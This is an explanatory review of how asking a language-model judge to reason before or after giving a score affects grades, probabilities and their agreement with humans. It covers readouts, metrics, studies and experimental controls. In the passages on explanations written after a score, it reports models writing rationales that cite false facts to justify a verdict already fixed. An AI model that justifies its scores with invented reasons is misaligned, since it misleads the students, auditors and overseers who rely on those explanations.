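# Reasoning before or after the score: how output order affects the judgements of language models

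## Output formats, scores and measures

People increasingly use language models to produce numbers, such as a grade for an essay, a probability that a customer will redeem a coupon, or a rating of another model's answer. Researchers call a model that scores or compares texts a *judge*. Some judges rate one text at a time, some rate two side by side, and some only name the better of the two. Whoever writes the prompt chooses whether the model writes its reasoning before the score, explains the score afterwards, or gives the score alone. Because a language model works by continuing text, this order determines which text the score can depend on.

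### One token at a time

Language models generate text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one and adds it to the text. The model then uses this longer text to compute the probabilities for the next token. Each token can therefore depend on the prompt and the tokens before it, but not on later ones.

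Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, point out that when a model judge writes its score first, the score cannot depend on the explanation that follows. Stopping the model right after the score would therefore leave the score unchanged. The request for an explanation can still shift the score, because it comes earlier, in the prompt.

Let x be the prompt, r the written reasoning (the *rationale*) and s the score. A score written first comes from the probabilities p(s | x), and a score written after a rationale comes from p(s | x, r). The dispute over output order is about whether r lets the model weigh the evidence or replaces the evidence with a poorer summary of it.

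### The same prompt in three formats

In Chiang and Lee's experiments, the formats differ only in the prompt's closing instruction. Before it, each prompt describes the task (for instance, rating the coherence of a news summary from 1 to 5), states the criteria and supplies the article and the summary. The table paraphrases the three instructions, and its outputs are invented.

| Format | How the prompt ends | What the model might write |
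|---|---|---|
| Score-only | Give the score and nothing else. | 3 |
| Score-first | Begin with "Rating:", then explain the rating on the next line. | Rating: 3. Rationale: The summary covers both events but jumps between them. |
| Reasoning-first | Begin with "Analysis:", then give the rating on the next line. | Analysis: The summary covers both events but jumps between them. Rating: 3 |

Papers use different names for the two output orders. Chiang and Lee call score-first "rate-explain" and reasoning-first "analyze-rate". Many others refer to judging with or without chain-of-thought, meaning the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

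Software often asks for JSON, a format made of named fields, instead of free text. The order of the fields then determines whether the score or the explanation comes first, as the closing instruction does in a free-text prompt. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, Gemini 2.5 and later models write the fields in the order listed in the developer's schema. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, quotes the same rule from OpenAI's documentation. A developer who lists "score" above "explanation" has therefore chosen score-first output, perhaps without noticing. One participant in the thread complained that OpenAI's test page sometimes reordered the fields on saving, which could switch the format without warning.

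Another format splits the reasoning and the score into two calls. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) had models grade how difficult texts are to read. In one condition, a first call analysed the document, and a second call received both the document and the analysis and returned the score. This doubles the computation. As in a reasoning-first answer, the score can depend on both the document and the analysis, but the second call starts afresh with its own instructions.

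### Native reasoning

Developers now train most leading models to reason before their visible output begins. Because of this *native reasoning*, the visible order of an answer doesn't reliably show whether the model reasoned before scoring. An answer that opens with a score may follow long hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reasoning models generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden tokens before the response.

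Users cannot switch off reasoning in many current models. *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, the Claude Fable and Mythos 5 models, Google's Gemini Pro models and Grok 4.5 to 4.7 among those that always reason. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects any request for zero reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a line in the prompt requesting a direct answer did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above (effort is the setting for how much a model reasons). With such models, a "score-first" prompt probably still produces hidden reasoning before the score.

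UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on easy prompts even at a high effort setting, so a single dataset can contain some scores that follow reasoning and some that do not. Experimenters can check for this using the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reports for each response.

Researchers have more control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study of classifiers that flag unsafe text and unsupported answers, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) turned off native reasoning by placing an empty pair of thinking tags at the start of the output. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss always produces some reasoning, so Thieffry and Martinc left out its score-only results. Chiang and Lee used a GPT-3.5 model that had no native reasoning, so their comparison of formats avoids this problem, though the model is now very old.

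### Taking a score from the model

When the model is about to give a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. These probabilities form the *score distribution*, and a *readout* converts them into a single number. The simplest readout is the mode, which is the most likely token. Another is the mean, which is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability.

A judge's score can be read as its most likely token or as the mean of its probability distribution over scores. Suppose a judge rates two answers on a scale from 1 to 9. For answer A it puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, and for answer B it puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 5. The most likely token is 7 for both, so they tie, but the means are 7.4 and 6.2, so A wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the most likely token produced ties in 35% of comparisons when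 the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored answers without reasoning, and that the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also reports that scoring with the whole distribution usually beats scoring with the top token, because the top token alone discards the judge's uncertainty.

To use the distribution, an experimenter must find the right position in the text. This is easy if the prompt fixes a phrase such as "Rating A:". Otherwise, Wang and colleagues use the last position where the score tokens together hold more than half of the probability, and they record the lowest score if there is none. The calculation is simpler for a yes/no question. To predict whether shoppers would respond to offers, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, divide the probability of YES by the combined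 probability of YES and NO.

The remaining readout is a *written number*. For example, the model writes "70" on a scale from 0 to 100, and the experimenter takes it as 70%. This method needs only the text, and it is often the only choice because UK AISI records that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject requests for token probabilities at every effort setting.

The effect of the readout also depends on the output format. A rationale written before the score tends to commit the model to one verdict, which narrows the score distribution, an effect called *sharpening*. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 0.103 for GPT-4o's ratings of single answers without reasoning and 0.039 with it. With so little spread, the mean and the most likely token give nearly the same score. For this reason, Thieffry and Martinc used the most likely token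 in every condition, so that a change of readout would not be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. Their score-only condition therefore loses any benefit the mean would have added.

Sharpening describes what happens after one particular rationale. The model could have written others, and the full distribution under a reasoning-first prompt is an average over all of them:

p(s | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(s | x, r), summed over every possible rationale r.

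Repeated sampling approximates this average. Chiang and Lee drew 20 outputs for each text and averaged the ratings, so their scores reflect some of the variation between rationales. Wang and colleagues generated a single rationale, picking the most likely token at each step. Both studies call the condition reasoning before rating, but they measure different quantities, which alone could make their results differ.

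### Measuring whether a score is good

For most judging tasks, human opinion is the only standard, so researchers compute the *correlation* between the model's ratings and human ones. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for their ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of text pairs that the model orders as people do, minus the share it orders differently. Each measure equals 1 for perfect agreement and is near 0 when the ratings are unrelated.

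A judge that marks everything two grades too low can still correlate perfectly with human graders, because correlation doesn't measure whether the grades themselves match. Thieffry and Martinc therefore also report quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement on the grades beyond what chance would produce and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. When Google's gemma-3-27b-it assigned school grades to news articles without reasoning or examples, its rank correlation was 0.81 but its kappa was only 0.43.

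*Accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts. In comparisons of two answers, Wang and colleagues give half a point for a tie. In yes/no tasks, accuracy depends on a threshold, usually 50%, above which a probability counts as a yes.

*AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It doesn't require a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

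A user who can tolerate very few false alarms needs a stricter measure, the *detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate*. The experimenter raises the threshold until the classifier flags at most, for example, 1% of the negative cases, and then counts the share of positive cases it still catches. Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned safety classifier, when it reasoned first, had an accuracy of 80.6% and caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at the usual threshold, but it also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. Under a 1% limit, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts. With 1,000 safe texts, this limit allows ten false alarms, so the threshold must lie above the eleventh-highest score among them. A few safe texts with near-certain "unsafe" scores can therefore greatly lower the detection rate.

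The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Stating the true probability gives the best score on average. Accuracy lacks this property because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit when the event happens.

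### When ranking and calibration disagree

Probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The Brier score partly reflects calibration, while AUC depends only on how the probabilities rank the cases. Adding a constant to every probability, or shrinking them all towards zero, leaves the AUC unchanged as long as the ranking stays the same, but may change the Brier score a great deal.

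Kraisingkorn and colleagues gave the same 2,000 coupon offers to one fine-tuned model and collected its answers in three ways. Customers had redeemed 19.9% of the coupons.

| Readout | AUC | Brier score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of YES, score-only | 0.697 | 0.469 | 75.9% |
| Probability of YES after a rationale | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21.3% |
| Written number, before any verdict | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22.2% |

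The score-only readout has the highest AUC, by a small margin, but by far the worst Brier score, because its probabilities are nearly four times too high on average. Writing a rationale first brought the probabilities down to about the right level but did not improve the ranking of customers. A forecast of 19.9% for every customer would have an AUC of 0.5, but its Brier score of about 0.159 would be better than those of two of the three readouts.

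The ranking of customers by predicted probability matters most when choosing who should get a coupon, while the level of those probabilities matters most when setting the budget. Errors in level are also easier to repair. Given past outcomes, a user can rescale inflated probabilities without changing the ranking, but such rescaling cannot correct a wrong ranking.

### Weighing several pieces of evidence

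Many judgements require *evidence integration*, which means combining several pieces of evidence into one judgement and giving each the weight it deserves. In simple cases, probability theory gives the correct answer.

Take an event with a prior probability of 20%, and two independent witness reports about it. A report's *likelihood ratio* tells how many times more probable the report is if the event happened than if it did not. Let the first report have a ratio of 4, which favours the event, and the second a ratio of 1/2, which counts against it. The calculation runs on odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence:

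- The prior odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- The first report multiplies them by 4, which gives 1, or 50%.
- The second multiplies them by 1/2, which gives 0.5, or 33%.

A judge that ignores the second report answers 50%, and one that ignores the first answers 11%. The order of the reports should not matter, because multiplying in either order gives the same product. A single answer near 33% is weak evidence that a judge combined the reports correctly, because a judge that simply averaged 50% and 11% would answer about 31%, and averaging is wrong in general. A test therefore has to vary the reports and check whether the answers change as they should.

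Essay grades and ratings of chatbot answers come with no likelihood ratios, and there the correct weights are a matter of opinion.

*Post-hoc rationalisation* is reasoning that justifies an already settled judgement without affecting it. *Genuine updating* occurs when the content of the reasoning changes the judgement in the direction the evidence warrants.

An explanation written after the score can only justify that score, because the text "cannot feed back into the score", as Kraisingkorn and colleagues put it. A rationale written before the score may have influenced it or may only justify it, and telling which takes controlled experiments. A score can also move away from the truth as a model reasons. Chegini and colleagues interrupted a model after each token of its reasoning about a harmless text and measured the probability of "unsafe", which rose from 9% to 99%.

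## Arguments for reasoning first and for scoring first

Supporters of both orders start from the fact that a score can depend only on the text before it. Those who favour reasoning first argue that written steps give the model more computation, that the score can draw on what those steps establish, and that an explanation written after a score will justify the score whether or not it is right. Those who favour scoring first reply that prose can omit or distort evidence the model could have used directly, that a single rationale commits the model to one line of thought, and that a mistaken critique leads to a mistaken score. Some add that a model gives a better score when the prompt also asks it to explain the score afterwards.

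### Extra computation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers allow cannot be completed in one pass. The model can overcome this limit by writing down intermediate results, because each new token starts another pass that can use them.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes this argument precise. Without written steps, transformers of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided the length of the model's internal vectors grows slowly with the length of the input. In the paper's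 experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as iterated squaring, where each squaring needs the previous result.

The length of the reasoning also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that adding steps in proportion to the logarithm of the input length adds little computing power, while adding them in proportion to the length itself adds more. These theorems concern growth with input length, so they don't set a minimum length of reasoning for a particular essay, but they give little reason to expect much extra computing power from a two-sentence rationale about a long document.

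Older experiments on arithmetic fit the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of school maths problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it didn't.

Whether the argument applies to scoring depends on what the score requires. Multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the witness example above, is the same as adding their logarithms. The additions can be done in any order, so a model could in principle combine a handful of reports in a single pass, though working out what each report is worth may take longer. Grading a proof requires following a chain of dependent steps, but rating a paragraph's fluency probably does not.

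*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) states that intermediate reasoning is useful when the direct answer is harder to model than the reasoning and the answer that follows from it. Step-by-step arithmetic clearly meets this condition. The condition may not hold for a model already trained on thousands of labelled outcomes, because that training improved its direct answers.

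Recent results suggest that a little extra reasoning can be enough to improve grading. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had models mark 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their maths answers. GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters (kappa) rose from 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 at low effort, then levelled off. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at about 0.79 at every level tested, though its lowest level still included some reasoning.

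Extra computation also doesn't have to come from meaningful text. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing on common benchmarks from meaningless filler placed before the answer, but newer models do gain from it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that filler such as a list of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51%, with no written reasoning. If a reasoning-first prompt improves a score, part of the gain may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than the reasoning in them.

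### Scores that use the reasoning

The second argument for reasoning first is that the rationale becomes part of the model's input when it generates the score. If the model writes in its rationale that a summary has the wrong date, the score can reflect that error.

Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) gave this reason for trying both orders in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*. They asked GPT-4 to rate the truth of political statements from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with the verdicts of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, accuracy on the LIAR dataset was 64.9% when the analysis came first and 62.9% when the score came first. The test set has 1,267 statements, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the two-point gap is only weak evidence that the order affected accuracy.

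The two prompts also differed in more than order. The model was told to give "a thorough analysis" in the reasoning-first prompt, but only to explain its reasoning in the score-first prompt. On LIAR, the outputs totalled about 314,000 tokens with reasoning first and 118,000 with the score first. Even a reliable gap between the results could therefore have come from the longer analysis rather than the order.

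One author also read 50 of the explanations and judged that every one fitted its score. We would expect this if the score followed from the explanation, but also if the model was already likely to give a particular score and wrote an explanation to match. The agreement therefore cannot show which came first in the computation, even when we know which was written first.

The argument therefore has two premises: different rationales lead to different scores for the same input, and those differences reflect the evidence. If a judge's score rises whenever its rationale happens to open with praise, the first premise holds but the second does not.

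### Explanations that follow a score

Pelrine and colleagues also expected that a model that gives its score first will write an explanation to match it. Models tend to continue a text consistently, and the score is now part of the input to the explanation, just as the reasoning was part of the input to the score in the earlier case.

While preparing training data, Kraisingkorn and colleagues gave a model the known outcome for each customer and had it write a rationale leading to that outcome. For customers who had not responded to an offer, about half of the draft rationales cited a disqualifying condition that was false for that customer. The researchers removed these by requiring every fact in a rationale to appear in the prompt. They had supplied the verdict, whereas a score-first judge picks its own, so a model could invent facts at a quite different rate in ordinary judging.

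This is a good argument against trusting explanations written after a score, which matters to a student appealing a grade or an auditor reviewing a decision. It does not show that the scores are worse. A judge that scores first can give an accurate score and then a false reason for it, because a reason written after the score cannot affect it.

An explanation written after one score can still affect later scores in the same output. If a judge rates accuracy, explains the rating and then rates clarity, the clarity rating can depend on that explanation. A false reason invented to defend the accuracy score could then affect the clarity score.

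### Evidence lost in prose

The main argument for scoring first is that reasoning passes the evidence through a *text bottleneck*. Kraisingkorn and colleagues argue that a direct probability of YES draws on everything in the prompt, and that training on yes/no outcomes improves exactly that probability. A rationale includes only a few facts, and they write that evidence it omits or distorts "cannot be recovered downstream".

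Ordinary reasoning-first output does not literally discard evidence, because the prompt is still in the context when the model writes the score. The score s comes from p(s | x, r), where x is the full input and r is the reasoning. An ideal predictor given both x and r would never do worse than one given x alone, since it could ignore r. Evidence is permanently lost only if the score comes from r alone, for example when a second call receives the analysis without the original document.

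The argument must therefore be about how real models use their context. Transformers use *attention* to set how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. A rationale that ends "this customer rarely uses coupons" puts a short conclusion right before the score, while the purchase history that contradicts it may be spread over hundreds of earlier tokens. If the model relies mostly on its own conclusion, the history has little effect even though it is still in the context.

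An experimenter can measure the difference with the witness example. If the rationale discusses only the first report, a judge that relies entirely on the rationale will answer 50%, while a judge that returns to the prompt can still give the correct 33%. If the experimenter then keeps the rationale fixed and changes the second report's ratio in the prompt from 1/2 to 1/8, the correct answer falls to 11%, but the judge that relies on the rationale still answers 50%.

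Kraisingkorn and colleagues report results that fit the argument, though they did not run this test. In one fine-tuned model, the rank correlation between the predictions and customers' past redemption rates fell from 0.72 to 0.31 when a rationale came first. They also observed that the rationales tended to give a plausible account of a shopper's decision rather than the statistical regularity the model had learned.

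People may have a similar problem. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu and others, 2024) took its tasks from cases in which people do worse when they deliberate. According to a summary in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025), written reasoning can also reduce models' performance on such tasks. The analogy suggests where written reasoning might do harm, particularly in judgements that rest on patterns that are hard to put into words. It is weaker as an explanation, because a person who deliberates may forget their original impression, whereas a model can still read the whole prompt.

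### One rationale as one draw

Another argument for scoring first applies even if every rationale is reasonable. Under a reasoning-first prompt, the full score distribution is an average over all the rationales the model might write. A judge that answers once samples only one of these rationales, so its score depends on which one it happens to write.

Suppose a judge rates an essay from 1 to 5. With probability 0.6 it writes a rationale about the essay's strong argument and gives a 4. With probability 0.4 it writes one about the weak structure and gives a 2. Averaged over rationales:

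- The mean score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2.
- The variance is 0.6 × (4 − 3.2)² + 0.4 × (2 − 3.2)² = 0.96.
- The standard deviation is √0.96, or about 0.98.

If a second essay always scores exactly 3.0, a judge that uses the mean will always rank the first essay higher, since its mean is 3.2. But a judge that writes one rationale will rank the second essay higher 40% of the time, whenever it happens to write about structure.

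The same example explains sharpening. Once the judge has written about the strong argument, it is certain to give a 4, and the standard deviation of its score distribution is zero. The original spread of 0.98 now appears only as disagreement between one run and another. In general, the total variance has two parts:

Var(s | x) = average over r of Var(s | x, r) + variance over r of the mean score given r

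A judge's uncertainty about a score consists of the uncertainty that remains after a typical rationale and the disagreement between rationales. The score distribution after a single rationale shows only the first part. Wang and colleagues argue that the distributions they measured were narrower because the judge loses its initial uncertainty when it commits to one reasoning trace.

Always choosing the most likely token, as Wang and colleagues did for their rationales, makes the result repeatable but does not solve the problem, because the judge generates the same rationale on every run and ignores the others it could have generated. If that rationale happens to be about structure, the judge will prefer the rival each time.

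Sharpening is desirable when, for example, a model works through a sum correctly, because the steps have settled the answer. Wang and colleagues note earlier research in which sharpening accompanied better numerical reasoning. Sharpening is harmful when it reflects an arbitrary choice of emphasis. Repeated runs help to tell these cases apart, since good calculations should agree on the answer, while arbitrary emphases will often lead to different scores.

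Averaging removes random variation in the score, but the mean can still be wrong. If experts would give the first essay a 2, the judge with one rationale correctly prefers the rival 40% of the time, while the judge that uses the mean never does.

### Whether the direct score equals the average

The case for scoring first also assumes that a score given without reasoning equals the average over rationales. Probability theory requires this equality for a single consistent set of beliefs, but a language model need not satisfy it. The model computes its direct score in one pass, without generating any rationales to average. The two prompts also contain different instructions, so the input x differs slightly. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats the average over thinking traces and the probability without thinking as separate quantities.

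The coupon results described earlier are a clear counterexample. On average, the fine-tuned model's probability of redemption was more than 50 percentage points lower after a rationale than without one. Each offer had its own rationale, and chance variation between rationales would largely cancel out across the 2,000 offers, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested a closely related condition. If a reasoner updates rationally, its expected belief after reasoning equals its belief before, because a change it could predict should already be part of the earlier belief. He and colleagues had models reason about forecasting questions, posts from a debating forum and decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed at each stage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers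 then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀

Under rational updating, the slope β₁ is zero. A positive slope means higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, which the paper calls *belief entrenchment*. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the debating forum. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts 0.5 higher gains an extra 0.05 on average at each reasoning step. In forecasting, slopes further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores.

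These results are evidence against the assumption that reasoning leaves the average belief unchanged. But He and colleagues took the starting belief from the opening of the written answer, which may differ from the probability the model would give without any reasoning. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are also well behind current ones.

Newer models can be much more consistent on a similar test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as a news source's history of correct and incorrect reports. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden state (for instance, that the source is careful), and the probability of the event given each state. Combining the last two estimates should reproduce the first. The average discrepancy was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude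 Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

Potash's test did not compare direct scores with averages over rationales, because its hidden states were facts about the world and the models reasoned before answering. Its results still make it plausible that the best current models come closer to the required equality than the coupon model did. Longer reasoning did not go with greater consistency. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

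### What averaging restores

A user who wants reasoning but doesn't want the score to depend on a single sampled rationale can generate several rationales and average their scores. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes repeated sampling as a way to estimate the model's answer distribution from random draws, known as a Monte Carlo estimate. Repeated sampling also reveals disagreement between rationales, which can't be seen from one rationale alone.

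In the essay example, the first essay comes out ahead 60% of the time with one rationale, 68% with the mean of 5, about 83% with the mean of 21, and about 98% with the mean of 101. The percentage rises slowly because 3.2 and 3.0 are close together compared with the spread of 0.98. A larger gap between the two essays would need far fewer samples.

How the user combines the samples also matters. The mean approaches 3.2, while a majority vote approaches 4, the most common score. The first essay ranks higher under both methods here, but against a rival that always scores 3.5, it would correctly lose on the mean but win on the majority vote.

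The evidence on small numbers of samples is mixed. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority vote over three runs agreed better with human judgements than a single run did on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the vote even beat the best of the three runs. Frohn, however, found no significant gain in accuracy from up to seven runs. Reasoning was off or at its minimum in those runs, and repeated calls nearly always gave the same mark, so a vote could rarely change the result.

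Averaging also cannot recover evidence that every rationale omits. If all of a judge's rationales leave out a customer's past behaviour, the average score may barely reflect it. Kraisingkorn and colleagues found that combining three samples closed only 28% of the gap between reasoning-first and score-only predictions. More samples might have closed more of the gap, but the remainder is also consistent with the rationales sharing the same omissions.

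### Wrong critiques

A rationale can also contain a mistake. A judge might claim that a correct proof skips a case, or that a summary invents a quotation that is in fact in the article. Once the false criticism is in the context, a low score is the consistent continuation. This supports scoring first only if the score follows the mistaken critique and a score given directly would have been better.

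Wan and colleagues' experiments are relevant to both conditions, although they used multiple-choice questions and small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a measure of a model's prior beliefs, the researchers used the probabilities it gave each answer before any reasoning. They then had it write a rationale and answer again. Four stronger models voted on which answer each rationale supported, which separated mistakes in the rationale from final answers that did not follow it.

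The detailed analysis covered Mistral-7B on everyday-knowledge questions. As the model's prior belief became more confidently wrong, its final accuracy fell steadily, but how often it chose the answer its rationale supported changed much less. The model was mostly following bad rationales, as the argument requires. But many of those rationales defended an answer the model already favoured, so in those cases a direct answer would also have been wrong.

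Scoring first helps only when reasoning would turn a right answer into a wrong one, and it hurts when reasoning would correct a mistake. On the study's everyday-knowledge questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 71.1% without reasoning to 69.0% with it, so reasoning spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected. OLMo2-7B's accuracy on the same questions rose from 62.3% to 76.6%, and all three models improved on algebra problems. Answers changed most often when the model's prior belief was weak, which suggests that a wrong critique is most likely to mislead a judge that starts out unsure.

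### Expecting to explain

Chiang and Lee found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings generally agreed better with human ratings when the prompt asked for a rating and then an explanation than when it asked for a rating alone. They suggested that a model asked to explain its rating is more likely to give one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to human ones are easier to explain.

Asking for an explanation could also work by steering the model towards the careful reviews in its training data that give reasons with their ratings, or simply by removing a restrictive instruction. Chiang and Lee's results give some support to the second possibility. Ratings usually improved when they let the model answer freely instead of demanding only a score, even though it still mostly wrote just a number.

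If the effect is real, it is a reason to prefer score-first output to score-only output, but not to reasoning-first output, since a reasoning-first prompt also asks for an explanation.

Exploiting it would also take little compute, because the user can request an explanation and stop the model as soon as the score appears. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes roughly this set-up, with OLMo2-32B as the judge. Putting the score before the explanation produced closer agreement with human annotators than putting it after, and cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10. Ten tokens leave almost no room for an explanation, so any benefit must have come from the prompt's mention of an explanation or from the absence of a rationale before the score. A third condition, with no mention of an explanation in the prompt, would have separated these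 two causes.

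## Controls that separate updating from rationalisation

Comparing two prompts can show that their scores differ, but seldom why, because the prompts usually differ in several ways. Researchers separate the causes by adding conditions, or *arms*, that each change one thing. A full experiment on output order first changes only the order, then replaces or edits the rationale to test whether its content matters.

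### Changing only the order

The simplest fair test changes only the position of the score and keeps the model, evidence and instructions the same. Both prompts ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and a three-sentence explanation, but one asks for the rating first and the other asks for it last. The experimenter also measures the score the same way each time, for example as the mean over the tokens 1 to 5 right after the word "Rating:".

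Kraisingkorn and colleagues came close to this design. In their reasoning-first condition, they stopped the model at the end of its rationale and added the same request for YES or NO that the score-only prompt used, so they measured both probabilities after the same words. The instructions still differed, because only one prompt asked for reasoning. They therefore ran another comparison, on shopping vouchers, that changed only the position of the decision. The model ranked customers better when it decided first.

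Most comparisons are less strict. A reasoning-first prompt often asks for a longer or more careful explanation, as Pelrine and colleagues did when they requested "a thorough analysis". Sampling settings, which control how randomly tokens are picked, can also change with the format. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) compared direct answers with answers after native reasoning on a letter-counting task, and they acknowledge using different sampling settings for the two modes of their Qwen models. The number of samples averaged for each score can also differ between conditions.

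Hidden native reasoning is harder to remove. In Kraisingkorn and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 used hidden reasoning in both conditions, so they could vary only the order of the visible answer.

Identical runs give different verdicts on some items, so an experimenter should run at least one arm twice. Suppose two score-only runs differ on 8 of 100 items. If a score-only run and a reasoning-first run also differ on 8, the comparison gives no evidence that the rationale changed anything.

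Repeated runs do not replace a varied set of items, however. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) collected 185,271 usable scores from eight judges but for only 20 texts. They therefore based their margins of error on the 20 tasks, because more calls about the same text give little information about how a judge would score a different one.

### Reading the early score from a separate branch

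To learn whether a rationale changed a score, an experimenter needs to know what score the model would have given without it. The experimenter can ask for a score, a rationale and a second score in one conversation, but the first score then becomes part of the input to the second. If the two scores agree, the rationale may have had no effect, or the first score may have anchored the second.

Branching avoids this problem:

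1. Prepare the context up to the point where the answer begins, and save it.
2. Continue one copy with "Rating:", record the score distribution and discard the copy.
3. Continue a fresh copy, which contains no score, with the rationale. Then add "Rating:" and record the distribution again.

Xue and colleagues gave their models the letters one at a time. After the last letter, they split each conversation into two branches, one in which the model answered directly and one in which it reasoned first. Both answers therefore started from the same history.

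Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how much showing a model its first answer affects its final one. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and then asked for a final answer, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the prompt showed its first answer, and in 32.5% when the prompt showed "xx" instead. In both cases, the researchers knew the model's initial confidence from the token probabilities. They also included a condition with no visible answer and no advice to measure the baseline rate of changed answers.

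A score from another source can also anchor a judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave judges a made-up earlier score for a text, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. The average rating fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and ratings fell reliably for seven of the eight judges. The prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole drop. In the one case where the researchers tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the added information reduced the effect. Telling a model to ignore its first score is therefore a poor substitute for branching.

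Anchoring can also occur within a single answer. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had a judge rate summaries on four qualities in one output. Ratings that came later in the output agreed less with experts' ratings.

Some experiments deliberately leave the first answer in the context. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, study how models revise their decisions when another assistant disagrees, which requires the model to know what it decided. They generate one first answer per question and reuse it in every follow-up prompt, so differences between the follow-ups cannot come from different first answers. The design does not measure what the model would conclude without seeing a first answer.

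### Adding text without content

The score-only arm is the baseline. In the score-first arm, the explanation comes after the score and cannot affect it, so any difference between the two arms beyond ordinary disagreement is an effect of the instructions.

A rationale before the score adds both content and extra tokens, and the filler control separates their effects. The experimenter replaces the rationale with meaningless text and reads the score after the same cue. The difference between the score-only and filler conditions measures the effect of format and extra computation, and the difference between the filler and own-rationale conditions measures the effect of content.

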